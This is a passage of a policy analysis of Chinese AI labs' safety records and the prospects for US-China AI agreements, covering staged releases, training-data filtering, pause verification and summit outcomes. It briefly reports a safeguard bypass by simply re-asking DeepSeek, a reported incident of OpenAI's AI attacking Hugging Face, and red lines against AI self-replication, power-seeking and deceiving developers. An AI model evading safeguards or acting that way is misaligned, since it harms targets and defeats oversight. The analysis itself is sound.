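Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and the labelling of AI content, and both scored higher than Meta in it. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. These results are roughly what one would expect if the companies work hardest on the harms that Chinese regulators check. The panel described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

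The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that does good safety work in private will score badly. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's survey. xAI in the United States and Mistral in France failed as well, so nationality explains only part of the result.

Some Chinese disclosures are quite frank. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, in which the company says that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get round a model's safeguards. According to the index, Alibaba Cloud discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But these individual disclosures do not commit either company to act when a test goes badly.

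Outside tests have found weak safeguards. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's protections against cyber misuse simply by asking again, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found similar weaknesses in most of the coding models it tested, so the criticism also comes from within China. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety assessments that companies can register for, but a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away.

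### Restraint by Z.ai and Moonshot

Two releases in 2026 are better evidence than any pledge, because the companies gave something up. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos Preview four months earlier. Z.ai may have copied Anthropic or arrived at the same approach independently. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but Z.ai lost control over GLM-5.3 once it published the weights.

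Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the previous model, which scored 33%. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also covered the change in its 29 October issue.

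Moonshot's choice to filter its training data suits open models, because users can often undo safety training with a few steps of further training but cannot recover knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, though they note that users can still supply the missing information when they run the model. Much of the research they cite on filtering is Western. Filtering also has a drawback for defenders, since a security team like Hugging Face's would want a model that understands attacks.

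Moonshot reduced a capability that customers value, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with American ones. It is hard to explain that choice only as a bid for international standing, although a company that publishes its weights also has reason to fear blame or new rules if criminals use its model. The restraint was modest, and nothing obliges Moonshot to filter its next model.

No Chinese lab appears to have shown comparable restraint over recursive self-improvement. Two months after TC260's warning, Z.ai said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Z.ai announced this aim the same month it published the framework with Concordia AI. Outsiders will be able to check whether Z.ai applies the Shanghai red lines for loss of control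 to the new model, its most ambitious project, if it publishes the test results.

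## What these readings mean for international coordination

If Z.ai publishes such results, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide whether to believe them, much as Chinese readers have had to do with Anthropic's reports. According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

Rival governments have made agreements without trusting each other, and most Chinese criticism of Western labs is compatible with an agreement. The criticism mainly affects the terms a Chinese negotiator would ask for.

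### Terms that would answer the critics

The commercial reading supports outside checks on AI companies. Someone who thinks Anthropic warns about AI to raise its share price will not trust the company's own statements, but might trust an inspector's. Bank supervisors likewise check a bank's accounts without first settling whether its directors are honest. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is also a reason for obligations to bind the company, whoever runs it.

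Observers who think a company's limits give way to the state would want the American government to be a party to any agreement. Anthropic could make a promise to a Chinese lab and be unable to keep it, as its foreign customers learned from the June directive. Washington could also turn to a company that had made no promises, as the Pentagon did in February.

Readers who see safety as a way to contain China would want equal terms, which in practice means limits on American labs too and some relief from chip controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has said that calls for regulation blur into calls for advantage. That fairly describes Amodei's September essay, which called for both regulation and American advantage.

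Only the belief that the danger is invented would rule out an agreement to slow down, because a country that held it would be giving up progress for nothing. Few of the Chinese critics believe this, and officials do not. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called in an article for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks".

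Gabriel Wagner concludes from such statements that "there is more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Wagner's evidence is the third AI Safety Governance Framework, whose warnings largely match Amodei's. The newspaper places Wagner at Concordia University, but this is almost certainly an error for Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai thresholds.

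The claim is correct about the risks, but there is much less agreement on remedies. The same article notes that China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development and that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. A government can share Amodei's list of dangers and still have strong reasons to keep developing AI, especially if it expects the other side to do the same.

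### An illustrative game

A simple game shows how much that expectation matters. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each choose between pacing their labs and letting them race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America paces | 4 for each | America 0, China 3 |
| America races | America 3, China 0 | 2 for each |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If both countries pace, neither gains by cheating. A country that raced alone would be ahead but in danger from its own models, so it would get 3 instead of 4. But a country that paces alone gets nothing, so two governments that both prefer pacing may still race because each fears being the only one to hold back.

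Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that American labs will pace. China's expected payoff is 4*p* if it paces and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it races. Pacing is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2. This requires *p* to exceed two thirds, so Beijing could think the Americans will probably keep their word and still do better by racing.

Distrust of the labs lowers *p*. The Chinese analyst in the earlier calculation thought there was a 30% chance that a lab put safety first, and raised that to 68% after the lab made a sacrifice. Suppose a safety-first lab would keep to an agreed pace 90% of the time, and a strategic one 40% of the time.

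| What the analyst believes | Chance that American labs pace | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that the labs put safety first, no inspections | 55% | Race |
| 68% chance, after a costly sacrifice, no inspections | 74% | Pace |
| 68% chance, but a 20% risk that Washington orders the labs to race | 59% | Race |
| 30% chance, with inspections that make strategic labs comply 80% of the time | 83% | Pace |
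| 30% chance, with the same inspections and the same 20% risk from Washington | 66% | Race, by a hair |

Inspections raise the figure more than the sacrifice does, without improving the analyst's opinion of the labs. But they do not remove the risk that Washington will override the companies, so an agreement that required lab inspections but did not bind the US government could still fail.

Inspections also reduce how much a country loses by pacing when the other cheats. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing again, which leaves both with 2. Pacing against a cheat is then worth 1 on average instead of 0, and cheating against a country that paces is worth 2.5 instead of 3. Beijing then needs a 40% chance that the other country will pace, down from two thirds, and China would do better to pace in every row of the table.

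The payoffs change if getting ahead means dominating the other country. The day after Amodei's essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as ABC News reports. If the payoff for racing while the other side paces rises from 3 to 5 to reflect that belief, racing is worth 3*p* + 2 and pacing is still worth 4*p*, which is smaller for every possible value of *p*. Even if Beijing were certain that American labs would pace, it would do better to race, and Washington would reason the same way. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust is no longer enough because each side gets its highest payoff by racing while the other paces.

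Inspections still help, because with the same even chance of detection, cheating against a country that paces is worth 3.5, less than the 4 from pacing. The required chance returns to two thirds. An agreement has to depend more on catching cheats as the lead becomes more valuable.

Which game the two countries are playing depends largely on what their leaders think advanced AI will do. If they expect it to reliably obey its owner, a big lead looks very valuable, and a payoff of 5 is about right. If they think it may escape its owner's control, winning the race looks dangerous too, and 3 is closer. Evidence about loss of control, such as the reports on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, could make an agreement easier even if it didn't increase anyone's trust in American companies.

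The game leaves out two important facts. The United States is ahead, so equal pacing does not give the two countries equal results. Governments also choose more than once. They can begin with a small restriction, see whether the other side follows, and stop if it does not, which makes cooperation easier than it appears in the tables.

### Fudan's objections to verifying a pause

The calculations assume that inspections work. Fudan University's June paper on Anthropic's pause proposal gives three reasons to doubt this: developers can hide training, the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and too many people are working on it. The paper adds that no independent verification body or agreed standard exists.

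The most serious objection is that training could be hidden, which also worried She Zongming. Data centres are harder to watch than missile silos, and Anthropic itself conceded that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear arms. Governments can hide even more than companies can. Fudan points to the eight companies whose AI the Pentagon is putting on classified networks.

However, frontier training leaves physical traces. It takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them need enormous amounts of electricity and cooling. The research group Epoch AI has tracked the largest of these sites since 2025 using satellite images and building permits. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power a country has, but they cannot tell from above what the chips are doing.

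In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The lab would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would later check that the recorded training would produce the saved snapshots. Regulators would also track chip sales, so that a lab could not train models on chips they didn't know about.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues took this further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six largely independent ways of checking work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, such as employees who report violations. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once, so no single method needs to be perfect. But Baker and colleagues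 warn that nobody has yet built or properly tested some of the devices, and that governments could not rely on the system without significant further research.

Trust in the hardware is another difficulty. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials who suspect an ordinary American chip are unlikely to accept one with an American-designed monitoring function, and American officials would feel the same about a Huawei chip. Separate monitoring devices that engineers from both countries can take apart look more promising.

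Data centres would go on serving customers during a pause, so inspectors would also have to distinguish that work from training. Pretraining is fairly easy to tell apart from serving customers, but reinforcement learning is harder because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. She Zongming's DoNews column rightly lists these stages separately.

Fudan argues that a frontier model now lasts only weeks or months before a better one replaces it, so the models diplomats had in mind would be obsolete by the time they agreed on a pause. Anthropic had cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent, but missiles change more slowly than AI models.

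Negotiators could avoid much of this by limiting computing power instead of naming models or abilities. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted such a treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation used in any training run and tracked chips to enforce the cap. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would have been technically sufficient at the time, but acknowledged that better training methods could weaken it. If the computation needed for the same result halved each year, the cap would have to halve each year too. Their draft therefore also bans some research, though research is far harder to check than chips.

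Fudan is partly right about speed. A limit on computing power would last longer than a limit on named models, but it would still need constant revision by someone both countries accept. A slowdown would ease the problem, since the technology would change less while it was in force.

The argument about numbers is the weakest of the three. Very few of the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups working on AI can afford thousands of advanced chips. Fudan notes that no pause could cover all these groups, but it would not need to. The main gap would be small groups just behind the frontier, which could continue to train models whose weights are already public. Better methods will let them do more with less computing power. A pause would give the leading labs time for safety work, but the rest of the field would keep catching up.

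Some verification is already possible without new hardware. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's development had sped up is the sort of measurement a pacing agreement would need. But METR is an American organisation that works at the company's invitation. Beijing would want a team it had helped to choose, and would have to give a similar team access to DeepSeek or Z.ai. On present evidence, nobody could verify a worldwide pause in 2026. A limit on very large training runs could probably become verifiable within some years if governments paid for the research. A ban on using AI to improve AI may never be verifiable to the same standard.

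### What Trump and Xi agreed

The governments have so far attempted something much smaller. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI "promising". Researchers at the same Fudan centre rejected Anthropic's pause the following month, so their doubts were about that proposal and the company behind it, not about talks between states.

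On 20 September, four days before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Washington, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Specialists interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management even though the two sides distrusted each other.

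Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit. "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also," he wrote, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). This did not quite match China's position, since Xi used the meeting to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The United States and China agreed to communicate about AI, but neither accepted any limit on developing it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety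 channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Chinese commentators had explained the talks in the terms they usually apply to American labs. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and others thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI anyway. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi's third meeting that year, the Commerce Department did tighten them, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

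After the third meeting, in Shenzhen, the two governments gave rather different accounts of what they had agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, that the leaders agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

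The Chinese account contains no such agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi's phrase could apply equally well to weapons or chatbots. China may have accepted Bessent's version in private, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a commitment. Other governments would be unwise to rely on Bessent's version until Beijing confirms it.

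### Xi's World AI Cooperation Organization

China also has its own plan for a wider body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI, which he contrasted with one country playing alone. He also offered help to countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the Global South.

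An organisation like this would address the complaint that Amodei's plan starts with democracies and admits China later. But Chatham House sees the organisation as a competitive move to counterbalance American influence over the rules. Chatham House argues that Beijing and Washington are both preoccupied with who may have AI models and neglect what the models do. If that is right, the organisation could spread Chinese models and training courses to dozens of countries without making an accident at a frontier lab less likely.

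The United States is also unlikely to join a body that Beijing designed and that many see as a rival. Without US membership, the organisation could not oversee most of the companies that Chinese critics complain about. It may still be useful for sharing defences with governments that have no frontier lab but would suffer in an attack.

### Companies, governments and scientists

Companies can slow down fastest. Anthropic postponed its next model without asking any government, and the delay gave Chinese observers a reason to raise their estimate of *p*. But Chinese companies seem unlikely to join an American-led pact. Anthropic refuses to sell to them, and they probably could not sign one without Beijing's approval. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia tells The News International that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty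 capability". Fudan University adds that company initiatives that no state enforces may become tools of geopolitical competition.

Only governments could satisfy all the critics, because they can bind every lab in their territory and admit inspectors. But they are also slower and have more at stake. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering he would not allow strong regulation of AI, and Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment warns in The News International that neither government seems ready for a real loss-of-control incident. Su thinks Beijing might respond better, since it has more direct authority over infrastructure and companies.

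Chinese and Western scientists have written the most far-reaching proposals for coordination. Senior researchers from both sides have met since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving their developers. In Shanghai in July 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, and asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

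None of the signatories can make a company obey, and people who attend such dialogues are more worried about AI than most of their colleagues, but they do have indirect influence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds cover much the same dangers as the Beijing red lines, and Yao belongs to the association that advises the Chinese government on frontier risk. Scientists can also do preparatory work that diplomats cannot, such as agreeing on how to test a model for hacking ability or building a monitoring device that both sides are willing to trust. Joint research on verification would be especially useful because it would make a later pause possible without committing anyone to one.

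### Which agreements look plausible

Incident notification is the most plausible agreement because the two governments have already accepted it in principle. Beijing could agree to it without taking a view of Anthropic's motives, and it would not change either country's position in the race. If runaway agents attacked a country's banks or power grid, its government would want to know quickly that the other side had not ordered the attack. Even a leader who thinks talk of losing control is exaggerated would have reason to avoid wrongly blaming the other government.

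The channel is still mostly an intention. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent originally proposed it for incidents that threaten national security, a threshold that the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, might not have met. Both sides also have a reason to stay silent, since a warning reveals what their models can do and how badly they were guarded. Gong Ke's proposal for mandatory reporting by companies would help, because a government can only warn the other side about incidents it knows of.

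An exchange of testing methods is nearly as plausible. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses methods that Western evaluators would recognise. The main obstacle is that a good test for hacking or biological weapons also describes what a dangerous model should be able to do. The governments would therefore probably share procedures but keep the most sensitive questions secret.

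Both countries could plausibly declare that humans must take part in major military decisions, because commanders in each have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. But compliance would be nearly impossible to check, and "major" could be interpreted in many ways. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were stricter, since they excluded lethal autonomous warfare of any size.

The United States and China seem to share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol for this purpose. But several leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, a practice Beijing presents as its gift to developing countries. A strict protocol would end that practice for the most capable models. A looser one might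 copy Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which seems achievable but would only delay access by criminals and terrorists.

A verified pause does not look plausible now. The tools for verifying one are unfinished, neither president wants a pause, and the Chinese advisers who spoke in Hong Kong in December argued against slowing down. A cap on recursive self-improvement has somewhat more support among experts on both sides, but it would be the hardest rule to verify, and Z.ai and Tencent are openly pursuing the kind of self-improvement it would forbid.

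A deal to relax chip controls in exchange for limits on Chinese labs is also unlikely in the near future, even though it would best answer the charge of containment. Washington left chips out of the September talks and tightened the controls in November. The controls may also be losing some of their bargaining value. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the H200 chips Nvidia may still sell there because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". Washington will have less to offer each year that it waits if he is wrong, but if he is right, relief from the controls will stay valuable to Beijing for some time.
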